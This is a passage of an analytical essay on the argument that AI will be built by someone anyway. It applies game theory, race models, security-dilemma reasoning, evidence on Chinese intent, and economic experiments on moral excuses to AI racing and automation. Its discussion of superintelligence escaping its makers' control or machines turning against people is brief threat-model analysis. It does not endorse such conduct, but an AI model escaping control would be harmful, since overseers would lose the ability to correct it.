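A company that tries to set an example for its rivals assumes that they will react to what it does. In the defensive and competitive-loss forms of the argument, each side is also watching the other and reasoning in the same way. A government builds a weapon because its enemy may be building one, and the enemy sees this and has the same reason to build. Because each side's actions depend on what it expects from the other, it is especially hard to judge premise 3, the claim that nothing the builder can do would change the outcome.

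### One table, two games

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race to build a powerful machine or hold back. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, and the other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 5 or 3 | 1 |

Both states prefer holding back together (4 each) to racing together (1 each), and each does worst if it holds back alone. Only the payoff for racing alone is uncertain.

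Suppose a state gets 5 if it races alone, 4 if neither state races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises would not help, since each state would gain by breaking its promise. The payoffs themselves would have to change, for example through a penalty that reduced a lone racer's payoff by more than 1.

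If racing alone yields only 3, each side does best to hold back when its rival holds back and to race when its rival races. This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 50%.

In an assurance game, the belief that "they will build it anyway" can create the race it predicts. Suppose each state thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back. Holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back. Then a minister in one country announces that the other will build the machine anyway, and her colleagues lower their estimate to 40%. The other government had no such plan, but it hears the speech, expects the first country to race, and lowers its own estimate to 40% too. Holding back is then worth 1.6 and racing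 1.8, so both race. The minister appears to have been right, although her speech caused the race.

An outsider could not tell afterwards which game the two states had been playing, because in both games they end up racing and each can point to the other's programme as proof that it had no choice. A race is therefore weak evidence for premise 3. The premise is nearly true in the prisoner's dilemma, unless the states can agree on penalties. But in the assurance game, either state could have prevented the race by convincing the other that it would hold back.

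The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 3.9, holding back would make sense only if a state were at least 91% sure its rival would do the same, and few governments are ever that sure of each other.

Companies that use the competitive-loss form of the argument are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in neither game. Suppose two firms could each sell software that replaces translators. The translators' lost wages don't appear in the firms' payoffs, and a firm that sells alone gets the whole market. If both can make money by selling, the firms may not prefer mutual restraint, and trust between them would not help the translators. Succession, by contrast, would happen to the builders as well as everyone else, which is the main reason to think the payoff for racing alone might be 3 instead of 5.

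### Cutting precautions to finish first

Builders also choose how careful to be while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions and equals 1 − s.

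A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's skill. If the gap in skill is g and the leader's level of precaution is s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own level below s − g. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − g to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than g/e, so g/e is the highest level of precaution the leader can choose without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is then 1 − g/e, or zero if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

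With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is zero when enmity is 0.2, 60% when it is 0.5, and 80% when it is 1. The leader has the same skill in all three cases, but it takes more risks as enmity rises because the laggard is more willing to take risks to beat it.

Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to reduce the leader's margin. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better of two teams is ahead by a third on average, while the best of five is ahead of the second best by only a sixth. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Large differences in skill reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and enmity matter most when taking risks counts for more than skill.

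Their most surprising result was that information also increases the danger. If two teams at full enmity know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses precautions of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much caution it has to give up to win, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain.

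This complicates the hope that openness will calm a race. Learning that a rival intends to hold back helps in the assurance game, but learning that a rival is close behind does harm in this model, and an inspector who visits a data centre might discover both.

### When a disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a safe victory by its most hated rival. That is hard to accept if the disaster is succession or human extinction, which the team would suffer too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning after a pause carries no such risk. A safe win is worth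 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe, where C can be greater than 1.

The next table applies their formulas to the case in which the winner takes everything and the states are fairly certain what building the machine requires. In the last column, one state is ahead and would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
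|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses, the laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Equal states face a prisoner's dilemma or a similar case when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Pausing is easier to justify if a safe loss is less bad. When the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the first threshold falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8.

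Advocates of racing are afraid that the leader will pause while the laggard races. If that happens, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to about 33%.

The harm from human extinction would presumably be much more than ten times the value of a safe win, which puts both states in the bottom row. But governments act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. They argue that this room is growing, citing researchers' open letters, opinion polls and the government summits on AI safety that began in 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about how governments weigh the risks. A voter can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without changing what a president thinks he would gain by winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that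 the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which tilts its results toward pausing. If careful development still carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, pausing would bring less benefit. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

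### Why defence looks like attack

When a state tries to make itself safer, it often makes its rivals less safe. The rivals respond, and everyone may end up in more danger. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can happen even when no state wants war, and it is worst when a state cannot tell whether its neighbour's new weapon is meant for defence or attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains how this would apply to superintelligence. A nuclear power relies on being able to strike back after an attack, and a machine that could find its submarines or stop its missiles would take that ability away. If China saw an American project close to success, it would have to prepare for the loss of its deterrent, even if the Americans wanted the machine only for protection. American advocates have not always sounded defensive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic,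 has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and so bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to build such a machine without a serious risk of war, and each undermines the case for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

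Theft makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the American work, the United States pays for both programmes, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to consider sabotage or a limited attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would go to war over this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But states have risked nuclear war before. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of it at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each look at the same balance of power and conclude that they were ahead,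 or that they were about to fall behind.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before criticising it. The case rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or probably will. If all four are true, the United States must not let an authoritarian government get there first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

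Advocates of racing can answer safety concerns by arguing, as Anthropic does, that safety research needs advanced systems to study. Those systems might also do some of the research themselves. Advocates can also argue that AI could begin to improve AI so quickly that a small lead would become a huge one within months. In that case, coming a close second might be no better than coming last.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety argument for racing. He said that a country with a comfortable lead could later give up part of it by slowing down to do more safety work at the most dangerous stage. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

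Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. At full enmity, a team 0.5 ahead can take more than twice the precautions of a team 0.2 ahead without losing its lead. But the gap is an input to the model. If the leader's effort to widen the gap makes the laggard hurry, steal or become more hostile, the gap may not widen at all, and greater enmity will leave the leader less room for caution.

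Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to slow down when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US government would want to, since it has called for "global AI dominance" but shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

### What racing does to the rival and to the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object mainly that racing speeds up the rival. A country that races gives its opponent a reason to fear defeat and evidence that an agreement to hold back is impossible. The two writers call racing potentially self-fulfilling. This is the same mistake the minister makes in the assurance game, except that here she would be announcing her own country's programme, not predicting the other's.

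A rival can also keep up by copying. It may be able to steal the leader's model, since leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, and only the top level is meant to stop the best-funded government hackers. It can also train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to ordinary customers. So the leader may pay the full cost of racing and gain only a short lead.

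Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that a race doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study the models at each level of ability before the next ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become less useful, because learning that a system is unsafe helps developers little if stopping would mean falling behind.

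Some dangers would remain even if every machine did what its owner intended. The owner might use it to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that, repeated disruptions might wear society down until it collapsed, or people might gradually hand control to machines because their competitors were doing so. Suppose each of these four dangers has a 5% chance of causing disaster, and there is another 5% chance that the machines turn against people. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 23%. Ensuring that machines obey their owners would reduce it only to about 19%, unless obedient machines also reduced the other four risks.

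Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that even winning the race may be worthless. People who want to race assume that a superintelligence could defeat the armies of a superpower, but then it could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Those who want to race also think that it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But such fast improvement would also make it hardest to control.

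Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy in the United States that the machine's makers were trying to defend, even if they could control the machine. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese.

These arguments are strong against someone who believes that the winner would dominate the world. They are weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary military advantage, like better aircraft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this outcome is quite possible. A model one generation ahead of a rival's might achieve very little, even if a lead of fifteen generations might let a country dominate that rival. If the advantage is ordinary, there is less to win but also less to fear from losing control, and racing alone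 might still be better for a country than holding back together. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could try to stay ahead in technology generally without trying to build superintelligence. The two goals would be hard to separate in practice, because the same chips and researchers serve both.

Their argument shows that the makers losing control would be as bad as anything a rival could do, but they decline to estimate how likely that loss is. A government therefore still has to compare how likely each outcome is.

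### If the rival does not hold back

A strong reply from advocates of racing is that restraint is useful only if the rival reciprocates. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they describe a case in which a government would build anyway. In their example, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. It considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower.

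As in the worse-builder form, this argument works only if building stops the rival. If both countries built and the risks were independent, the chance of ruin would be 28%, so the American project would need at least a 44% chance of stopping a Chinese one that would otherwise have succeeded. The example also assumes that Chinese domination is as bad as human extinction. A government concerned only with the survival of its own state might accept that, but most of the people it governs would presumably prefer domination to extinction.

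Racing is also not always the best response to a rival who races. In the Roussel model, when the cost of catastrophe, C, is 2 and the leader would win 90% of the time on equal terms, pausing while the laggard races is worth about 0.57 to the leader, compared with about 0.47 for racing. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning but avoids adding its own 15% risk of catastrophe. At the same C, if the rivals are equally matched, each does better to race once the other does. A rival's racing is therefore the strongest reason to race when the two are close, which is also when cutting precautions is most tempting.

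Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race and that each is less likely to do so if the other refrains. They therefore consider it unrealistic that a rival would race whatever happens, and do not say what a country should do in that case. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the problem for a government that puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 30%. In the assurance game, that government should race unless it can raise that chance above 50%.

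They try to show that the assurance game is the right model by adjusting a payoff table in steps. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and racing alone is worth 4. After arguing that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit, and that winning may not bring domination, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. Racing is still never the worse choice, because it does as well as restraint against a rival who holds back and better against one who races. The table becomes an assurance game only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that the two sides could cooperate on safety. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the two sides would cooperate, and advocates of racing deny that they would.

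Katzke and Futerman choose payoffs that let a state hold back with much less trust in its rival. They make mutual restraint worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. They infer that inspections need not be perfect. They are right if a race is as dangerous as they assume, but a government that already accepted their payoffs would need little persuading to hold back.

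Countries could also use threats to stop a rival who won't hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which each country would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and by missile as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they are unsure whether it would be wise. Better defences could leave missiles as the only effective threat, and progress in chips and software would eventually allow countries to build superintelligence without large data centres that an enemy could hit. A government might also attack a building that it wrongly believed housed a forbidden project.

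### Whether China is racing

For the American government, the rival is China, and the chance that it will hold back depends mainly on what it is trying to do. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that the world was not yet in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and companies let anyone download many of the best models. They would expect a real race to end all three. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who found no support in China's public statements or visible investments for the claim that it was racing to build AGI.

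Rendall and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in October 2026. They wrote that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also did not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race.

There is, however, some evidence of Chinese interest in superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is not national policy, but the replacement premise requires only that somebody else will build the machine. A Chinese firm that followed American companies closely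 for commercial reasons could build a similar system without any order from Beijing.

The judgment that China is not racing also comes from a small group. Dung co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, all critical of racing, and two of them rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. China's public statements and actions can't rule out a hidden programme, though Katzke and Futerman's point about the size of the data centres makes one less likely. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China is certainly racing for the same goal, but it doesn't show that China would stay out if the United States raced, or stop if the United States stopped.

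Some people who say China is racing have an interest in saying so. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on its use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. This applies the competitive-loss form of the argument to a whole country, and OpenAI would save money if the government accepted it. People with an interest in a claim can still be right, and fear of a rival can be mistaken even without such an interest. The scientists who feared a German bomb had none, but they kept working after Germany had given up on building one.

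American policy has not been consistent either. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his government has repeatedly loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not fully committed to a race. But a Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to the slogan than to the chip sales, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American account takes hold. American claims in 2025 that China was racing would then have helped cause it to race.

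## How people behave when they expect a rival to act

Economists can test on a small scale whether people behave worse when the replacement argument is available to them. They offer people money to do a little harm, let some of them expect that someone else will do it if they refuse, and count how many accept. Nobody can make the same comparison for the contest between the United States and China, because it can't be rerun without the speeches about a Chinese threat. The experiments also can't establish whether the argument justifies anything.

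### A mouse for ten euros

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked participants in Bonn to choose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed. The experimenters bought and cared for the ones that participants spared. Among people who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. Others bargained in one of two markets, where a buyer and a seller could agree to split €20 in exchange for a mouse's death. In the larger market, with several buyers and sellers, 75.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) cites these figures as the start of a debate about whether markets weaken people's morals.

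The result is a poor test of the power of "someone else will". In the smaller market, one buyer faced one seller, and either could save the mouse by refusing, so neither could truthfully say it would have died anyway. According to Ziegler and colleagues, even in larger markets of this kind, at least one of the two people in each deal could have reduced the number of deals by refusing.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) offers a simpler explanation for the difference, which is that the traders had more chances to accept a low price. In the smaller market, where 72.2% of the sellers had been willing to accept €10 or less, traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each trader accepted in any of them. People deciding alone had chosen only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the comparison in Zurich with 604 participants,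 giving both groups the same number of rounds. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but the experimenters would then cancel a 60-franc donation that paid for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many would let it be cancelled for 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no clear difference, but deciding ten times instead of once made a large difference. Of the 98 people who decided ten times outside a market, 41 named the same price every time, and 17 of those (41%) would accept 10 francs or less, just as in the single decision. The other 57 changed their price at least once. Of these, 51 would accept 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 24 would in every round. Most of the 51 seem to have had a standard that they kept in some rounds and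 not in others.

Even without a rival, a laboratory that decides afresh with each new model whether to go ahead may eventually give in. If it has a 10% chance of giving in each time, and the decisions are independent, it has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten decisions.

### When anyone can take the trade

To test the excuse properly, experimenters have to vary whether a person is pivotal, meaning that her choice changes whether the harm happens. Suppose eight people vote and a single yes is enough to cause the harm. Each voter is pivotal only if the other seven all vote no. If she thinks each of them has a 20% chance of voting yes, she has a 21% chance of being pivotal by her own estimate. If she thinks the chance is 50%, that estimate falls below 1%.

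In 2020, Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber published a study of group decisions of this kind, in which nobody could be sure their own choice would decide the outcome. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the study found support for the replacement excuse, and participants' beliefs about the others matched their own choices in the way it predicts. The causation could run in either direction, because someone who already intends to take the money may prefer to think that everybody else will too. In a 2016 paper, Falk and Szech found that almost a third of participants would pay to make their own part in a questionable outcome less decisive, apparently because they wanted the excuse.

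Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in an experimental market in Amsterdam, with participants in groups of five buyers and five sellers. Every trade earned the two traders some money and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The early trades gave the pair as much as €3.80 to share, but the last ones gave them only €0.20 for the same lost donation. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, each with 100 participants and a different limit on how many trades a person could make.

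| Limit on each trader | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried for a €0.20 trade |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

With a limit, a trader who held back reduced how many donations the group could cancel. Without one, the others could make all fifteen trades among themselves, so holding back made no difference as long as they wanted to continue.

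The last column probably exaggerates the effect. By the final trade in the one-trade market, four of the five buyers and four of the five sellers had already used their only trade, so most people couldn't have tried for it. Comparing what traders did in the unlimited market with what the same people chose outside it is more revealing. When they decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20, even though they would have kept all of it. The market ran four times, and repetition explains some of the rise from 9% to 83% in the market, but probably not much. In a separate group that made the individual decision four times, 49% would cancel a donation for €1.50 or less in the first round, and 59% would do so in at least one round.

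Once the limit was gone, the trades seem to have come from more than a few people without scruples, which suggests that the excuse mattered. Among the more scrupulous half of traders, 72% tried for the €0.20 trades, compared with 94% of the less scrupulous half. When the researchers formed new groups entirely from people with average scruples, and told them so, the groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

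A later version of the experiment, with 200 participants, gives the best evidence that expecting others to act makes people act. Just before the thirteenth trade, the researchers told some groups about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had tried to make that trade, and told other groups about a session in which nobody had. Traders who heard about the first session expected about 7.3 of the others to try, compared with about 3.6 among those who heard about the second. Of the traders who had to move first, 70% tried after hearing about the first session and 44% after hearing about the second. Since the researchers chose which session each group heard about, the traders' own greed can't explain the difference.

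The reason for this effect is less clear. People who hear that others are trading may conclude that holding back is pointless, which is the replacement excuse, or that trading can't be so bad, which is closer to conformity. Ziegler and colleagues also asked some traders how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. Their answers did not correlate with how many other traders they expected to be active, and did not show the same link with their own trading. The researchers suspect that the question was too hard to answer while trading, but it was the one that came closest to measuring the belief that the excuse depends on.

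The traders were right that others would step in. Spectators with no money at stake made much the same predictions, so wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain the traders' beliefs. But the others stepped in partly because they expected the same thing. Their shared expectation helped bring about what they expected, as the minister's prediction did in the assurance game, though here nobody gave a speech. Almost everybody in the unlimited market could truthfully say "if I don't, someone else will", although fewer than one in ten would have done it alone for that price.

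Trading in the markets with three trades or no limit also led people to underestimate how much others cared about the donation. A laboratory founder who infers from a rival's conduct that the rival doesn't care about safety could be making the same mistake, and the rival could be making it about the founder.

### Disapproving and doing it anyway

Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants whether most people would consider it appropriate to take €1 and cancel a donation. On average, traders rated this as somewhat inappropriate, with similar ratings in all three markets. So removing the limit changed what people did but not what they thought others would approve of. One participant wrote afterwards that their faith in humanity had taken a giant blow that day.

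This seems to conflict with work by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, who compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first one declined with situations in which nobody else could. An early version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), claimed that people do not use the replacement excuse where a social norm classes the action as immoral, but that it makes them more inclined to act selfishly where no such norm exists. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) were more cautious, writing that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse's effect. That fits the Amsterdam results better, since a norm could limit the effect without removing it.

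Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, set out partly to resolve this disagreement. The paper is a preliminary draft, written within weeks of collecting the data, and lacks some of the planned analysis. They surveyed 2,369 people in Germany, who chose between a cheaper product that caused more carbon emissions and a more expensive one that caused less. One choice was between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110. The researchers carried out one choice for real for a random fifth of the participants. Someone who had chosen the flight received the €25 difference in cash, while someone who had chosen the train triggered a donation that would cut emissions by as much as taking the train instead of the flight.

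Some participants first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they didn't. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read nothing extra. Similar sentences raised the share choosing an ordinary cotton T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though that result is statistically weaker, and had no significant effect on the choice between New Zealand and German apples. A third group read only neutral facts, such as that seats were still available, and did not choose differently from those who read nothing extra.

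The excuse changed what some participants did, even though it was irrelevant to the actual harm. If a participant chose the train, nobody else could cancel the donation. The excuse may have influenced participants because they were imagining a real journey.

The draft also suggests that people's expectations of what others will do matter more to their choices than their views of what they ought to do. Danzer and Holzmann asked about both, and only the expectations changed in line with the choices. The replacement sentence raised participants' estimates of how many others would choose the flight and the ordinary T-shirt, the two products that more of them chose themselves, but not the estimate for the New Zealand apples. Participants' approval of the choice rose for the T-shirt and the New Zealand apples but not significantly for the flight.

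So a norm may restrain people until they see, or expect to see, others breaking it. The traders in Amsterdam watched one donation after another disappear. They still thought cancelling a donation was wrong, but they had less reason to expect others to refrain. The strength of the norm could matter too. The Amsterdam traders thought cancelling a donation was only somewhat inappropriate, whereas in the leprosy experiment, just over half of a separate group of 62 people thought that most others would call taking the money very inappropriate. I think seeing or expecting others to break the norm is probably the main explanation, because news of an earlier session strongly affected the Amsterdam traders, but an experiment that varied both the norm and what people see others do would give better evidence.

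### Racing against a stranger

The market experiments involve harm to other people but no race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something closer to the race models. They recruited people online and paired them as heads of companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%,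 depending on the group.

These rules make it tempting to be slightly more reckless than the other company. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two companies that always choose safe development tie and get 59 points each. If one switches to unsafe development for a single round, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, which gives it about 99 points on average. But if each keeps trying to take slightly more risk than the other until both always choose unsafe development, they tie again and get about 7 points each.

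Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose it. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 people they analysed, 56% of choices were unsafe in both the 60% and 90% groups. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%.

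The finding in the paper's title is fragile and came from unplanned analyses. In one version of the statistical model, people who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but the effect was barely significant and appeared only when both companies had chosen safe development in the previous round. In another version, the same effect was not significant. For people who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. It would therefore be premature to say that falling behind makes people reckless.

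The other company's last move was a better predictor. In a simpler version of the model, someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would do so about 70% of the time after the rival had just done it. Even this link was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The link still fits the results from Amsterdam, where people also did more of what they believed others were doing.

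A larger gap in the experiment is that every participant had a rival, so they can't be compared with people who developed the same technology alone. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so they can't tell how much of the 56% was due to having a rival. Some people may have chosen unsafe development because it paid more each round. The setback also fell only on the reckless winner, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger a third person to win.

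*Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biologists by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, has the comparison that this experiment lacks. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they get most of the credit for a structure if they publish it first. The structures that seemed likely to be most important attracted the most competition, and biologists finished them faster and to a lower standard. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that the lower quality was at least partly due to competition, and not only to important structures being harder to get right.

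This is better evidence than a game with strangers, because these were trained people doing their own work, with their careers at stake. It supports the race models' general idea that people take less care when a rival might finish first. It is weaker evidence about dangerous work, since another biologist can correct a poor structure later and the mistake mainly wastes other scientists' time. We can't tell from this whether the same people would have rushed if a mistake could have killed someone.

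### From participants to builders

The participants in these experiments had little to gain or lose, and higher stakes on both sides could push behaviour either way. A student who cancels a vaccine donation for a few cents might well refuse to risk a city for a million euros, and another who refuses the cents might accept the million. The harm in the market experiments was also certain and immediate, whereas the harm AI builders face is uncertain and may be years away, and many of them believe the machine will do great good. Both give them more room for excuses than the traders had. But those who fear succession by machines expect to suffer from it too, which ought to make them more careful than traders cancelling a donation to strangers.

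The participants were also mostly students or people who take online surveys for money, while builders have chosen their field. Scientists who find the danger unbearable may leave or never join, which would make those who remain more willing to go ahead than an average group. But some people join an AI laboratory because they worry about safety. The Amsterdam results suggest that this may not help much, because most of the more scrupulous traders also joined in once no single person could stop the trading. Conscientious people hired by a company may likewise behave much like everyone else when they think holding back is useless.

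The traders in the unlimited market were perfectly interchangeable, but few builders are, so the excuse would be less true for a leading laboratory than for a trader in Amsterdam. The experiments show what people do when they believe premise 1, but not whether a particular builder is right to believe it. The researchers also built premise 3 into the rules by keeping the traders anonymous and giving them no way to make an agreement. Scientists in a small field, by contrast, know each other's names and can contact each other.

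Whether the excuse causes the act or follows it is less clear. The Amsterdam sessions with planted information and the German survey both show that the excuse can come first, since the researchers decided at random what people would hear before they chose. But another result from the German survey suggests that the excuse may also come afterward. Another group read that if they didn't take the flight, the seat might stay empty. This should have made them expect fewer other people to fly, but their estimate of how many would choose the flight rose by 6 points. They were also 12 points more likely to choose it themselves. Perhaps they chose the flight first and then preferred to believe that others would choose it too.

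The effect was also small. About a third of everyone in that survey chose the flight, and the replacement sentence added only 5.5 points, so most of the people who read it and flew would probably have flown anyway. For them the argument was at most a comfort, as it seems to have been for Hinton. A researcher deciding this year whether to join a laboratory is in a different position because she hears the argument before she chooses, often from people who have already joined.

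## Machines that take people's jobs or succeed humanity

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, use the replacement argument to recruit engineers. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that machines able to do entire jobs will inevitably exist because they will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. They say the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply. Dyos reported in Fortune that investors have welcomed such start-ups, while economists and policy experts have warned of mass unemployment.

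### Whether full automation is already decided

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that technologies come in a fairly fixed order because each invention depends on earlier ones, and that once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon takes the next step. They also argue that full automation would be good because it would bring great wealth and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives.

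Mechanize needs to claim that automation is desirable as well as inevitable, because inevitability alone gives nobody a reason to build it. If Mechanize can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back, so it matters whether an earlier date is better. Its advice to hasten automation therefore rests almost entirely on the claim that automation is desirable. Mechanize uses the claim of inevitability mainly to answer people who would rather prevent automation.

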